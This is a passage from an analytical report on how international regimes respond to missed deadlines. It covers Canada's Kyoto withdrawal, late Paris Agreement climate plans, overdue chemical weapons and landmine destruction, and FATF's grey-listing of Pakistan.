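Japan and Russia stayed in Kyoto but took no target for the second period, 2013 to 2020. The amendment containing the second-period targets entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. The deduction's legal standing was also doubtful, because Kyoto required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences and the parties had adopted the rules by an ordinary decision.

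The ban on selling allowances did not make up for this, because a country over its limit needs to buy them and usually has few to sell.

### Canada's withdrawal

Canada ratified Kyoto in December 2002 and accepted a limit 6 percent below its 1990 emissions, or about 558 million tonnes a year. In 2009 it emitted about 690 million tonnes, 17 percent above the 1990 level and 24 percent over the limit. If that gap had lasted for all five years, the excess would have been about 660 million tonnes and the deduction about 858 million, more than Canada emitted in a year.

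On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and the government notified the UN three days later. The protocol let parties withdraw on a year's notice, so Canada's membership ended on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. The enforcement branch could not have ruled on Canada's excess emissions until the expert reviews were complete, well after Canada had left.

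Kent gave two main reasons. The first was that Kyoto placed no limits on the two largest emitters, because the United States had never ratified it and China, as a developing country, had no target. The second was that meeting Canada's target would cost Canadians about C$14 billion, mostly to buy allowances from other countries.

The complaint about coverage was accurate, but it was already accurate when Canada ratified. The C$14 billion cost is more doubtful. Spread over 660 million tonnes, it comes to about C$21 a tonne, while international credits that counted towards Kyoto sold for around €5 at the end of 2011. Canada could probably have complied for much less by buying these credits, if its government had been willing to defend the purchases at home.

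No other Kyoto party withdrew, and nearly all those that stayed met their limits, some by buying emission units. Many had easy targets because their economies had collapsed after 1990 or shrank in the 2008 financial crisis. Canada would have had to change its policies substantially to meet its target, and Downs and colleagues expect treaties that require such changes to need strong enforcement. Perhaps no realistic penalty would have kept Canada in while its largest trading partner stayed out. But Kyoto had nothing comparable to the ozone treaty's ban on trade in controlled chemicals with countries that left.

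### Why suspending trading rights worked better

The enforcement branch dealt mostly with record-keeping. To trade allowances, a country needed a reliable annual inventory of its emissions and a working electronic registry to track units. Expert reviewers checked both and referred serious faults to the branch.

UNFCCC (2008) published the branch's first decisions, which concerned Greece and Canada. Greece had moved responsibility for its inventory from one institution to another, and reviewers doubted that the new arrangement could do the job. Canada's registry was late. Canada had it running by the time the branch took up the case, and the branch dropped the matter. The government that later walked away from its emission limit had thus repaired a small fault promptly under the same system. Greece and five other countries lost their trading rights for a time:

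| Country | Main fault | Rights suspended | Rights restored | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Inventory system | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | Calculation of its allowance | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | Inventory system | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | Inventory system | August 2011 | July 2012 | 11 months |
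| Ukraine | Inventory system | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | Inventory system | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months |

The sanction put pressure on several of these countries because they had large surpluses of emission allowances to sell. Kyoto measured most limits against 1990 emissions, and heavy industry in the former communist countries had shrunk since then. Buyers such as Japan were paying for the surpluses, and prices were falling, so each month of suspension could cost a seller money. Fixing the problem was also inexpensive, because a government could hire inventory staff, assign responsibilities clearly and ask for a new review without closing a power station.

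Greece had no comparable surplus and still regained its rights in seven months, so embarrassment and the low cost of the remedy must explain part of the record. Croatia disputed the size of its allowance. It wanted to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 figure, which would have raised the allowance, and it appealed when the branch refused. It dropped the appeal in 2011 and regained its rights some months later.

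These cases show that withholding something a late party wants to use now can get quick results. They are weaker evidence that the same approach would enforce an expensive duty, because a country that would have to restructure its energy system could reasonably decide that trading rights were not worth the expense.

### The Paris date that almost everyone missed

Parties to the Paris Agreement must submit a new national climate plan, formally called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. The core of each plan is an emissions target that the country sets for itself. The treaty obliges a party to submit the plan but not to achieve its target. Plans are due nine to twelve months before the relevant UN climate summit. COP30, the 2025 summit in Brazil, opened on 10 November, so plans were due by 10 February 2025, a date the parties had confirmed in 2023.

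Fewer than one in ten parties to the Paris Agreement submitted their new climate plans on time. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 of 195 parties on time. Those that missed the deadline accounted for 83 percent of global emissions. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), 171 parties had submitted nothing by early April and six had submitted late, which leaves 18 on time. The two counts probably differ because Dunne looked for 2035 targets, while some committee members thought a new plan need not extend to 2035.

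Missing the deadline was already normal. Dunne notes that only five countries had met the equivalent deadline in February 2020, and most of the others submitted later that year or in 2021. The pandemic had not yet shut down most governments when the 2020 date passed, so it could excuse only some of that delay.

Governments gave various reasons for missing the date in 2025. EU officials said the bloc's approval process made it "basically impossible" to meet, although the nine-month rule was nearly ten years old. Australia's government wanted to wait until after an election. Unnamed Indian officials said they were in no hurry and that their plan would reflect disappointment with the climate finance agreed at the previous summit. Poorer governments told the committee about missing data, slow funding, staff shortages and armed conflict. The committee had no procedure for distinguishing parties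 that could not meet the date from those that had chosen not to.

#### September becomes the practical date

On 6 February 2025, four days before the deadline, UN climate chief Simon Stiell said it was sensible for countries to take "a bit more time" if that made their plans first-rate. He asked for plans by September at the latest, so that his staff could include them in a synthesis report, the UN's assessment of the plans' combined effect. Climate Home News' *UN gives countries more time to submit “quality” climate plans for 2035* described the February date as largely symbolic.

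The committee reminded late parties that it "has no ability to change those deadlines", and only the parties acting together could have done so. Late countries got no formal extension, but the UN's most senior climate official had publicly told them that lateness was reasonable. This leniency applied to every country, whatever its reasons for being late. In the model of credibility set out earlier, onlookers learn most from that kind of leniency, because a firm regime would seldom grant it.

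Stiell's speech cannot have caused much of the lateness in February, because he gave it four days before the deadline, when any country without a plan was going to miss it anyway. More than 170 countries had already told the UN they would submit sometime in 2025. The speech could matter more for the next round, because the officials writing those plans will remember it.

Most parties missed the September date too. IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs* reports that the plans received by 30 September covered only about 30 percent of global emissions. The UN warned that it could not give a robust global overview, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *World far off track to meet climate goals* (2025), so governments were about to negotiate without the assessment that the February date was meant to make possible.

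The summit itself had more effect. UNFCCC's *UN Climate Change Quarterly Update* gives 86 plans from 113 parties at the start of COP30, covering 69 percent of emissions. (The EU and its 27 members share one plan.) UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 53 parties submitting in November alone. But it also found that more than 50 others, expected at COP30, had put their plans off until 2026. The committee's 2026 meeting reports and a draft text from COP31, the November 2026 summit in Turkey, complete the sequence:

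| Date | Parties with a new plan | Parties without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (official deadline) | 18 | 177 |
| 4 April 2025 | 24 | 171 |
| 18 July 2025 | 32 | 163 |
| 2 October 2025 | 65 | 130 |
| 10 November 2025 (COP30 opens) | 113 | 82 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | 67 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 | 55 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 | 45 |
| 18 November 2026 (during COP31) | 167 | 27 |

The total falls from 195 parties to 194 in 2026 because the United States, which had submitted a plan in time, left the agreement.

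### A committee that can only help

The committee has twelve members and works in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive manner". It can talk to a late party, put it in touch with sources of money and expertise, recommend that it draw up an action plan, or issue a finding of fact. It cannot fine a party or suspend its rights.

In April 2025 the committee opened a case on each of the 171 parties without a plan, and it later asked them for an explanation by 22 September. By early October more than 45 parties had sent it nothing. The committee consulted with four parties that had requested it, by video because it had no money to meet in person, and began work on a guide to available support.

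It then wrote individually to the parties that had not replied, which numbered 28 in March 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026). By July, all but 12 had answered at least one of its notifications. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that members disagreed over whether to name these 12. They had postponed the question in March and postponed it again until September, when they would invite the 12 to a consultation before deciding.

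The hesitation to name the twelve countries is odd, because the UN's register of plans is public and on the day of the deadline Dunne had published a map of the countries that met it. Naming the twelve would have revealed only that they had ignored their letters. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, the parties formally declare a country in breach if it fails to report its data.

Christine Adam, the UN's legal director, told the March meeting that the committee's efforts had helped to resolve 50 cases in 2025, but many of these plans would probably have arrived without the committee. Submissions rose most sharply just before and during COP30, and in the previous round plans also came in slowly after a missed deadline. The committee's letters did produce replies, and once a government has given the committee a date, it can be asked to explain a delay. In July the committee decided to write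 to the parties whose promised dates had passed.

Parties did much better on another deadline that the same committee oversees. Progress reports on emissions and climate policy were due on 31 December 2024, though the poorest countries and small island states could submit theirs when they chose. Of the 120 parties bound by the date, 72 (60 percent) reported on time and another 11 had reported by early April 2025. By July 2026 only 14 had not reported. The Paris Agreement set no penalty for missing either date, so the lack of penalties cannot by itself explain why so few plans arrived in February. Reports are routine work for officials, whereas a new target needs a political decision. The exemption also removed many of the countries least able to comply from the count.

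Some committee members thought the deadline itself was part of the problem, and asked the parties to set a clear and explicit date for the next round and publicise it well. At COP31, UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026) would have urged the remaining 27 parties to submit as soon as possible, but it was part of a wider pact that failed over fossil fuels and finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). The parties also failed to agree on guidance for the features of national plans and postponed the item to their next session (Chatterjee and Kung, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, 2026).

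Meanwhile, in UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*, Stiell had given late countries another practical date, telling them to submit by 31 August 2026 to be included in that year's synthesis report.

### Were the late plans better?

Stiell defended the delay by saying that the quality of the plans should be "the paramount consideration". A strong plan in November would do more for the climate than a weak one in February, and some of the plans submitted on time were weak. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national targets, found the targets of Brazil, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. New Zealand's target added as little as one percentage point of cuts between 2030 and 2035. Climate Action Tracker's *Mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* (2025) found that only 11 of the 40 countries the group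 follows had submitted a target by June 2025, and only one of those targets was compatible with 1.5°C, provided the country also gave more money abroad.

The defence holds only if the later plans are clearly stronger, and the totals don't show that they are. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) treats the round as closed and still projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. Countries responsible for most of the world's emissions submitted after June 2025, so a marked rise in their ambition should have lowered that figure. However, the projection is rounded to a tenth of a degree, so it could hide small improvements.

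The UN's totals look worse but are harder to interpret. In October 2025, the UN estimated that national pledges would cut emissions by about 10 percent by 2035. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that a year later, after 154 countries had submitted plans, the estimate was 6 percent, against the roughly 60 percent needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. Part of the fall reflects the American withdrawal, and the earlier estimate relied on modelling for the many plans still missing, so the change does not prove that late plans were weaker than those submitted on time.

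A proper test would compare each late plan with the one the same government would have submitted in February, which nobody can observe. Some countries surely used the time well, especially those waiting for data or for money to hire analysts. Delay served other purposes elsewhere. The Indian officials linked theirs to a grievance over finance, and the Indian Express, which Dunne quotes, took their remarks as a hint that no ambitious upgrade was coming.

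Governments could meet the deadline and still set ambitious targets. The United Kingdom submitted its plan on time, and it was the only plan from the large emitters that submitted early that Climate Action Tracker rated compatible with 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement lets a party strengthen its target at any time, so a government that needed longer could have submitted what it had in February and raised the target in November. The UN would then have had more plans to assess before the summit.

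## Disarmament treaties: chemical weapons and landmines

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 require their members to destroy a whole class of weapon by a fixed date. The chemical weapons treaty allows extensions of up to five years in total. Russia and the United States used all five years and still had thousands of tonnes of weapons left, and the other members let them continue destroying them under closer supervision. The Mine Ban Treaty lets a country ask for more time to clear mined land as often as it likes, but allows no extra time for destroying stockpiled mines. Most of the countries that still have land to clear have been working on it for more than 20 years, and two countries are more than 15 years late in destroying their stockpiles.

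### A limit on extensions

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its original members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. They were supposed to destroy 20 percent within five years and 45 percent within seven. They had destroyed only about a quarter of all declared stocks by the final deadline in April 2007, according to *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011), published by the defence website SLDinfo.

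A country that expected to miss that date had to ask for more time at least a year in advance. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council made a recommendation, and the annual Conference of the States Parties decided. The Conference could grant only the minimum time necessary and could not extend the deadline past 29 April 2012, 15 years after the treaty took effect.

In December 2006 the Conference gave South Korea until the end of 2008, India until April 2009 and Libya until the end of 2010. It later moved Libya's deadline to the 2012 limit. Russia and the United States received the full five years. The extensions carried conditions, such as a requirement that Russia and the United States report on their progress every 90 days.

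*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal study, points out that the American request was odd. In April 2006 the United States, one of the two largest holders of chemical weapons, asked for the 2012 deadline while telling the Council that it did not expect to meet it. It suggested that the Council might consider what to do closer to the time. The Conference then set the 2012 deadline.

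Unlike the United States, South Korea and India finished early, South Korea in July 2008 by five months and India in March 2009 by one month. Each had only about 2,000 tonnes to destroy, so their cases are weak evidence on whether one country's lateness encourages others to be late. Albania, which had 16 tonnes, never asked for an extension. It told the Council two days before the April 2007 deadline that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out, and finished that July.

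### What was left in April 2012

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, sends inspectors to verify what each country destroys, so the size of the shortfall was never in dispute. Eurasia Review's *Russia Destroys 62% Of Its Chemical Weapons* gives Russia's total on the day of the deadline, and the U.S. delegation gave the American percentage to the Council that week. The other figures come from OPCW's *Overall Progress with Respect to the Destruction of the Remaining Chemical Weapons* (2012). They cover Category 1 weapons, the most dangerous kind, which made up nearly all of the two countries' stockpiles.

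| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stockpile (tonnes) | 39,967 | 27,769 |
| Destroyed by 29 April 2012 | about 25,000 (62%) | about 24,900 (90%) |
| Destroyed by 31 August 2012 | 26,631 (66.6%) | 24,924 (89.8%) |
| Remaining on 31 August 2012 | 13,336 | 2,845 |
| Planned completion | December 2015 | September 2023 |

The United States had much less left to destroy but expected to take far longer. Its remaining weapons were at depots in Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass, Kentucky, and neither depot had a working destruction plant. People living nearby had opposed incineration, and Congress had told the army to look for other methods. By August 2012, the Blue Grass plant was only 53 percent complete.

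The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reports that officials from both countries and independent analysts blamed the delays largely on health, safety and environmental standards. The treaty requires countries to give the highest priority to people's safety and the environment when they destroy chemical weapons, so a country that met the deadline by neglecting either would have broken another of its duties. This is a reasonable explanation for the American delay but a less convincing excuse, because the United States had known about the problem for at least six years and its own legislature had chosen the slower methods. The United States did not use the safety clause as a legal defence.

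Russia's main problems were money and a late start. It did not begin destroying its stockpile until December 2002, five years after it joined. In August 2010, when it had destroyed about 48 percent, its foreign ministry announced a delay of up to three years and blamed the financial crisis, according to The Moscow Times (2010).

The treaty requires each country to pay for destroying its own weapons, but other governments paid part of Russia's bill. The United States had funded disarmament in the former Soviet Union since the early 1990s under the Nunn-Lugar programme. In 2002 the G8 group of large economies promised up to $20 billion over ten years for a wider effort that included destroying chemical weapons. The United States contributed about $1 billion towards building a plant to destroy nerve agents at Shchuchye, near the Urals, which opened in 2009.

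The American law professor Koplow stresses in *Train Wreck* (2013) that Russia was late despite this help. But Shchuchye was one of only four Russian plants operating in the summer of 2012, and Russia would probably have been even later without that plant. Foreign money could not make up for the years before 2002, when Russia had no plants running.

In Libya, a heating unit broke down in February 2011, then civil war broke out, and UN sanctions stopped the country from importing parts for its disposal plants. (North Korea later made a similar complaint about sanctions under the ozone treaty.) Libya's new government also found and declared chemical weapons that the old one had hidden, which added to the work.

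### Carrying on without an extension

When Ahmet Üzümcü became head of the OPCW in July 2010, talks about the coming failure to meet the 2012 deadline were already under way. In a speech, Uzumcu (2024) recalls that there was no legal basis for moving the date. Arms Control Association's *CWC Parties Wrestle With 2012 Deadline* describes diplomats "scrambling to avoid a crisis" less than seven months before the deadline, which experts had long considered unrealistic.

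The parties could have amended the treaty, but they had already warned against rewriting or reinterpreting its terms. The treaty also has an article on sanctions, which lets the Conference suspend a country's rights, recommend collective measures or refer a case to the UN, but the Council did not consider using it workable. Suspension would not have destroyed any weapons, and the United States alone paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget. Russia and the United States could each have vetoed any action in the UN Security Council.

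In December 2011 the Conference instead decided what the three countries would have to do if they missed the deadline. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) confirmed that further extensions were "not possible". Countries that missed the date would have to finish "in the shortest time possible", at their own expense and under continued inspection. Each had to submit a detailed plan to a Council meeting immediately after the deadline, with a completion date and a yearly schedule for every existing plant.

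Each country also had to report to every regular Council session, brief members in private and explain what it was doing to speed up. The head of the OPCW would report separately, using information from the inspectors, and the Conference would review progress every year. Council delegations would visit Russia and the United States in alternate years and meet legislators if possible. Including legislators made sense because Congress controlled funding for the American programme and had helped decide how the weapons would be destroyed.

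The Council met on 1 May 2012, two days after the deadline. OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Eighth Session of the Executive Council* (2012) records that the Council expressed "concern" that the three countries had been unable to fully meet the deadline, and that it "considered and noted" their plans. The Council had already made a similar arrangement for Japan, which missed the same deadline for destroying the chemical weapons its army had abandoned in China.

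This was close to a plan of action, but without a formal finding of breach. The 2011 decision even accepted that the three countries would miss the date for reasons "unrelated to" their commitment to the treaty. The head of the OPCW had told members that nobody foresaw these reasons during the negotiations. That may be true of the talks that ended in 1992, but the United States had warned of the problem before the parties set the 2012 date.

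The Conference adopted the decision by 101 votes to 1, with Iran voting against. Iran wanted the text to recognise non-compliance, report it to the UN, set a very limited period for finishing the work and call a special conference to review progress. Its claim of non-compliance was legally strong, although it also had political reasons to embarrass the United States. Koplow, writing from Washington, also calls the American and Russian failures violations of the treaty.

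Iran was also right that the decision left the timetable open. The late countries chose their own completion dates, and the Council only had to consider and note them. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, the parties rejected Saint Vincent's first plan and got a much earlier date. But Saint Vincent had to reduce imports of refrigerants, while the United States had to finish two complicated chemical plants. A stricter date for the United States could have led to another missed deadline.

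*The OPCW's Arrangements* describes the decision as an informal non-compliance procedure and compares it with the ozone treaty's formal one. Its author took part in the last stage of the chemical weapons negotiations and recalls no discussion of such a procedure. The negotiators may have thought that the rules on extensions covered late destruction. They had limited how much extra time a country could have but had not said what would happen when that time ran out.

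The diplomats cared about formally keeping the 2012 deadline, but some coverage missed this. An article by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, carried by Eurasia Review, mistakenly said the parties had postponed the deadline until the end of 2015, which was Russia's own target.

### Five and eleven years late

Russia's plan looked realistic at first. It destroyed about 4,400 tonnes in 2011, and at that pace the 13,336 tonnes left in August 2012 would have taken about three years. But its last plant, at Kizner, did not open until the end of 2013. Russia moved its target to 2020 and finished in September 2017, 21 months after the earlier date it had given the Council.

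The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the treaty's final deadline but about two months ahead of the country's 2012 plan. Libya's last stocks left the country in 2016, and a German plant finished destroying them in late 2017.

The reports and visits may have helped keep the American programme on course, but Congress had also set a 2023 deadline in law, and communities near the depots wanted the weapons gone. The OPCW's supervision more clearly helped by making the delay visible, since members received verified figures several times a year.

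The figures cover only declared weapons, so a country can meet a destruction deadline in full and still keep weapons it did not declare. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

The missed 2012 deadline does not seem to have made the OPCW more lenient with the next country. Syria joined in 2013, and the Council gave it only until the middle of 2014 to eliminate its weapons. Syria missed interim dates for shipping out its chemicals, but the last of those it had declared left on 23 June 2014. Other countries destroyed most of the declared chemicals outside Syria. Syria was acting under the threat of American air strikes, so its case is weak evidence of how it would have treated an ordinary treaty deadline. Inspectors also later found serious gaps in its declaration.

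### More time for clearing mines

The Mine Ban Treaty gives a country ten years from joining to clear all antipersonnel mines from land under its jurisdiction or control. The country can then ask for up to ten more years, and ask again when those run out.

A country requesting more time must say how long it needs and why. It must describe the work so far, the money and equipment available and the obstacles, and explain how the delay would affect local people, the economy and the environment. A country asking again must also report what it did during the previous extension. The parties want requests about nine months before their annual meeting, so that a committee of member states can question the country and publish an analysis. The parties then decide by majority vote at the meeting.

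The committee also writes to countries before their deadlines. In January 2025 it asked Croatia, Ecuador and Oman whether they were ready to declare that they had finished, according to a committee report published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). Oman made that declaration in March. Croatia said it was on track for its deadline of 1 March 2026, and its interior minister, Davor Božinović, declared the country free of mines on 27 February 2026. Ecuador asked for another extension.

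Extensions have become normal. Fifteen countries received one in 2008, the first year the parties decided on requests. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 32 countries with current clearance dates, 26 of which have been working towards completion for 20 years or more. Since no extension can exceed ten years, nearly all of these 26 must have received at least two. That implies roughly 50 extensions, not counting those given to countries that have since finished.

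By October 2025, another 13 countries had asked for more time that year, and Senegal followed in November. In December 2025, Cambodia received its third extension, which moved its deadline to the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025). Its first deadline was at the start of 2010.

*Clear mines*, by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, says the treaty's drafters meant extensions for exceptional cases such as continuing conflict or very heavy contamination. The campaign thinks several countries would not have needed one had they started earlier or worked more efficiently. The United Kingdom was a clear example. By 2008 it had not begun clearing the Falkland Islands, the only mined territory it was responsible for, and it asked for ten more years. The other parties agreed but asked it to explain in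 detail how it would do the work. It began clearance in 2009 and, after a second extension, finished in November 2020, more than three years before its extended deadline.

Twelve of the 13 requests that countries made by October 2025 included a work plan covering several years. The exception was the request from Argentina, which has a clearance deadline because it claims the Falklands. Argentina had little to plan because it does not control the islands and Britain has already cleared them.

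#### Ukraine lets its date pass

Ukraine's deadline for clearing its mined land was 1 June 2016. Ukraine did not request an extension in time and was in breach until late 2018, when the parties granted one. Fighting in the east since 2014 had left it unable to clear much of the affected land, so it could have expected the other parties to consider a request sympathetically. Instead, they had no new deadline and no plan to review for more than two years. Eritrea also let a deadline pass at the end of 2020 without requesting an extension.

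Ukraine did not lose its treaty rights or face a fine. After it returned to the normal procedure, it received further extensions, the latest to 2033. The lapse therefore had little effect on how much time Ukraine eventually received, but it left the other parties without a timetable for those two years.

### No more time for mines in storage

The treaty gives countries four years to destroy mines in storage and provides no way to extend the period. Landmine Monitor reports that 94 countries have finished the job and have destroyed more than 55 million mines between them. Four countries with very large stockpiles missed their dates by years:

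| Country | Approximate stockpile | Due | Finished | Delay | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 3 million | March 2008 | June 2011 | 3 years | Sent the last mines to Germany for destruction |
| Belarus | 3.4 million | March 2008 | April 2017 | 9 years | The EU paid for a special plant |
| Greece | 1.6 million | March 2008 | Unfinished in late 2025 | Over 17 years | Used plants in Bulgaria and later Croatia |
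| Ukraine | Over 6 million | June 2010 | Unfinished in late 2025 | Over 15 years | The EU provided money, partly through a NATO agency |

Belarus and Ukraine inherited millions of Soviet PFM mines, small plastic devices filled with liquid explosive. Nobody can safely take them apart, and burning them gives off toxic fumes, so both countries needed specialised equipment. The EU's first attempt to help Belarus failed before the deadline, and a contractor did not start work on a plant until after 2010. Belarus was able to finish once it had the right equipment, so lack of capacity explains much of its delay.

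It explains less about Greece, a member of the EU and NATO with much easier access to money and equipment. Greece hired a company that sent the mines to Bulgaria to be destroyed. In 2014 an explosion at the plant there killed 15 people, and ten years later about 340,000 Greek mines had still not been destroyed. Greece began sending them to Croatia in 2024, but the transfers stopped in 2025. The explosion is a good reason for a pause, and a reminder that pressure to finish quickly can be dangerous, but it hardly justifies a delay of more than 17 years.

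The other parties repeatedly reminded the late countries and named them publicly, mainly through their own meetings and Landmine Monitor. In a 2019 action plan, they urged late countries to present "a time-bound plan for completion". This is much the same as what an extension request requires, but there is no procedure for approving the completion plan and no penalty for failing to produce one. Landmine Monitor sees no clear sign that either Greece or Ukraine will make significant progress soon.

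Ukraine's delay also left it with mines that it should have destroyed long before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Landmine Monitor reports increasing indications that Ukraine used antipersonnel mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale is unclear. These mines may not have come from the old stockpile, because the United States announced two transfers of mines in late 2024 and there are signs of production inside Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not allow during an armed conflict.

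### Did extensions make the delays longer?

Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their landmine stockpiles, while only 31 have completed clearance since the treaty took effect. These totals suggest that the answer is yes, but the two duties are too different for the totals to settle the matter. Soldiers can count stored mines in depots, whereas minefields may cross front lines and countries often do not know their boundaries. About 80 percent of the land that countries released in 2024 needed no clearance, because surveyors concluded from records, interviews and visits that it held no mines.

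Unlike landmines, chemical weapons have to be destroyed in specialised plants that can take a decade to build, and two countries held most of the world's declared stock. If the Mine Ban Treaty had capped extensions at five years, Cambodia might have cleared its land sooner, or it might have been in breach since 2015. The second outcome is plausible because a firm limit on destroying chemical weapons did not get the United States or Russia to finish on time.

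Greece and Ukraine are further evidence that refusing countries more time does not by itself make them destroy their stockpiles faster. Neither could get an extension for its stockpile, and Greece has moved very slowly even in peacetime. Refusing an extension works only if the country expects a consequence worse than being named in another report, and late countries rarely faced one under these treaties.

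The extension procedure at least produced information, because a country had to estimate how much mined land it had left to clear, give a schedule and answer questions before its deadline passed. Zimbabwe's first extension lasted less than two years because it needed to survey its minefields before it could say how long clearance would take. It later requested several more. A short extension followed by a better plan is more useful than a ten-year extension based on a guess, so the number of requests makes Zimbabwe's record look worse than it was.

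Extensions probably lengthened mine clearance in some countries. The treaty's parties have rarely, if ever, refused a request for one at their annual meetings, so governments have had little reason to treat the first deadline as final. In 2014 the parties set a goal of finishing all clearance by 2025, but only five countries finished in the following decade. Nine of the countries with current deadlines either released no land in 2024 or did not report whether they had. Some, such as Sudan, were at war, but Cyprus and Argentina were not.

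Several countries finished close to their extended dates, including Croatia, India and the United States under its 2012 plan. The dates may have kept officials working and legislators funding the work, but the countries could equally have estimated their needs well or let the work fill the time available. Britain's early finish in the Falklands counts against the last explanation, at least for a rich country clearing mines from a small area.

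OPCW inspectors checked what Russia and the United States destroyed, while the Mine Ban Treaty relies mainly on countries' own reports and campaigners' research. Repeated extensions would be less risky if the Mine Ban Treaty's members could verify progress as reliably as the OPCW can.

Flexible deadlines for clearing mines did not keep countries in the treaty when their wider interests changed. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left by June 2026, according to The Diplomatic Insight (2026). They cited the security situation in their region, which longer deadlines would not have addressed.

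For many other members, the more immediate problem is money, and the committee that reviews extension requests does not control funding. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, Russia had to satisfy a similar committee before it received part of its funding. Mine clearance donors decide for themselves which countries to fund, and in 2024 just over half of the international money for clearance went to six heavily contaminated countries. Of the 12 countries with less than five square kilometres left to clear, only seven received any. Some of these 12 should be the easiest to finish, but they may have to keep asking for extensions because the remaining work is too small to attract a donor. In 2025 a group chaired by Norway began to study whether a voluntary trust fund could help.

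## Financial-crime rules: public listing when action plans expire

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and most other countries have agreed to follow its standards through regional bodies. It cannot fine a country, but it publishes the names of those with serious gaps in their controls, and foreign banks may then treat business with them as riskier. Several economists have tried to measure the cost to listed countries, so the evidence on official naming is better here than under the ozone, climate or disarmament treaties.

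### How a country gets on and off the list

The process starts with a mutual evaluation, which *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes in detail. A team of about five experts studies a country's laws and records, visits for about ten working days and drafts a report on whether the country has the right laws and whether they work. FATF's members discuss the report at least 27 weeks after the visit and have the final say on its wording.

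A country with poor ratings usually gets about a year to fix the main problems. If it does not, FATF agrees an action plan with it, sets a deadline for each item and adds the country to a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. FATF (2026) says these countries have committed to fix their problems "within agreed timeframes". FATF updates the list every February, June and October. If items are unfinished when the last deadline passes, FATF notes in its public statement that all deadlines have expired. A country leaves the list only after it has completed the plan and reviewers have visited to check that the reforms are in place.

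FATF can also move a country to its list of high-risk jurisdictions, the black list. In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025), FATF asks all countries to apply enhanced due diligence to listed countries, which means closer checks on customers and payments. In the worst cases, it asks for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings with the country.

Most regimes respond to a party after it misses a date, but FATF publicly lists a country when its action plan begins, so a missed date prolongs the listing. Extra time therefore has consequences for the country, whereas an extension under the Mine Ban Treaty has almost none. The grey list resembles Kyoto's suspension of trading rights, which also lasted until a country fixed the problem.

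### Pakistan: late at every review

FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018 with a plan of 27 items, mostly about terrorist financing. The items fell due in stages between January and the autumn of 2019. Pakistan missed the January and May dates, and in October 2019 FATF found that it had largely addressed only five items. FATF's statements after each review show what followed:

| Review | Items largely addressed | What FATF did |
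|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5 of 27 | Gave it until February 2020 and threatened to escalate |
| February 2020 | 14 of 27 | Gave it until June 2020 and repeated the threat |
| October 2020 | 21 of 27 | Gave it until February 2021 |
| February 2021 | 24 of 27 | Gave it until June 2021 |
| June 2021 | 26 of 27 | Kept it on the list and added a second plan of 7 items |
| October 2021 | 26 of 27, and 4 of 7 | Kept it on the list |
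| March 2022 | 26 of 27, and 6 of 7 | Kept it on the list |
| June 2022 | 27 of 27, and 7 of 7 | Approved a visit to check the reforms |
| October 2022 | All | Removed it |

FATF gave every listed country four more months because of the pandemic, so it did not review Pakistan in June 2020. It granted Pakistan's other extensions in response to the country's own progress.

In October 2019, FATF threatened to ask its members to warn their banks about dealings with Pakistan. It never did so, although Pakistan missed the next deadline and several after that. FATF let the deadlines slip, but it did not relax the condition for leaving the list. Pakistan stayed on the list for a year with 26 of 27 items done because it had not yet shown that it was investigating and prosecuting the senior leaders of terrorist groups. In 2022, a Pakistani court convicted Sajid Mir, a suspected planner of the 2008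 Mumbai attacks whom Pakistani officials had earlier said was dead. FATF accepted the last item that June.

Pakistan finished the second plan, which dealt mainly with money laundering, ahead of schedule. By then it had experience with the work and could see that it had little else to do before it could be removed from the list. This is some evidence that a party treated leniently after missing one set of deadlines can still meet the next, provided it continues to suffer consequences for the delay.

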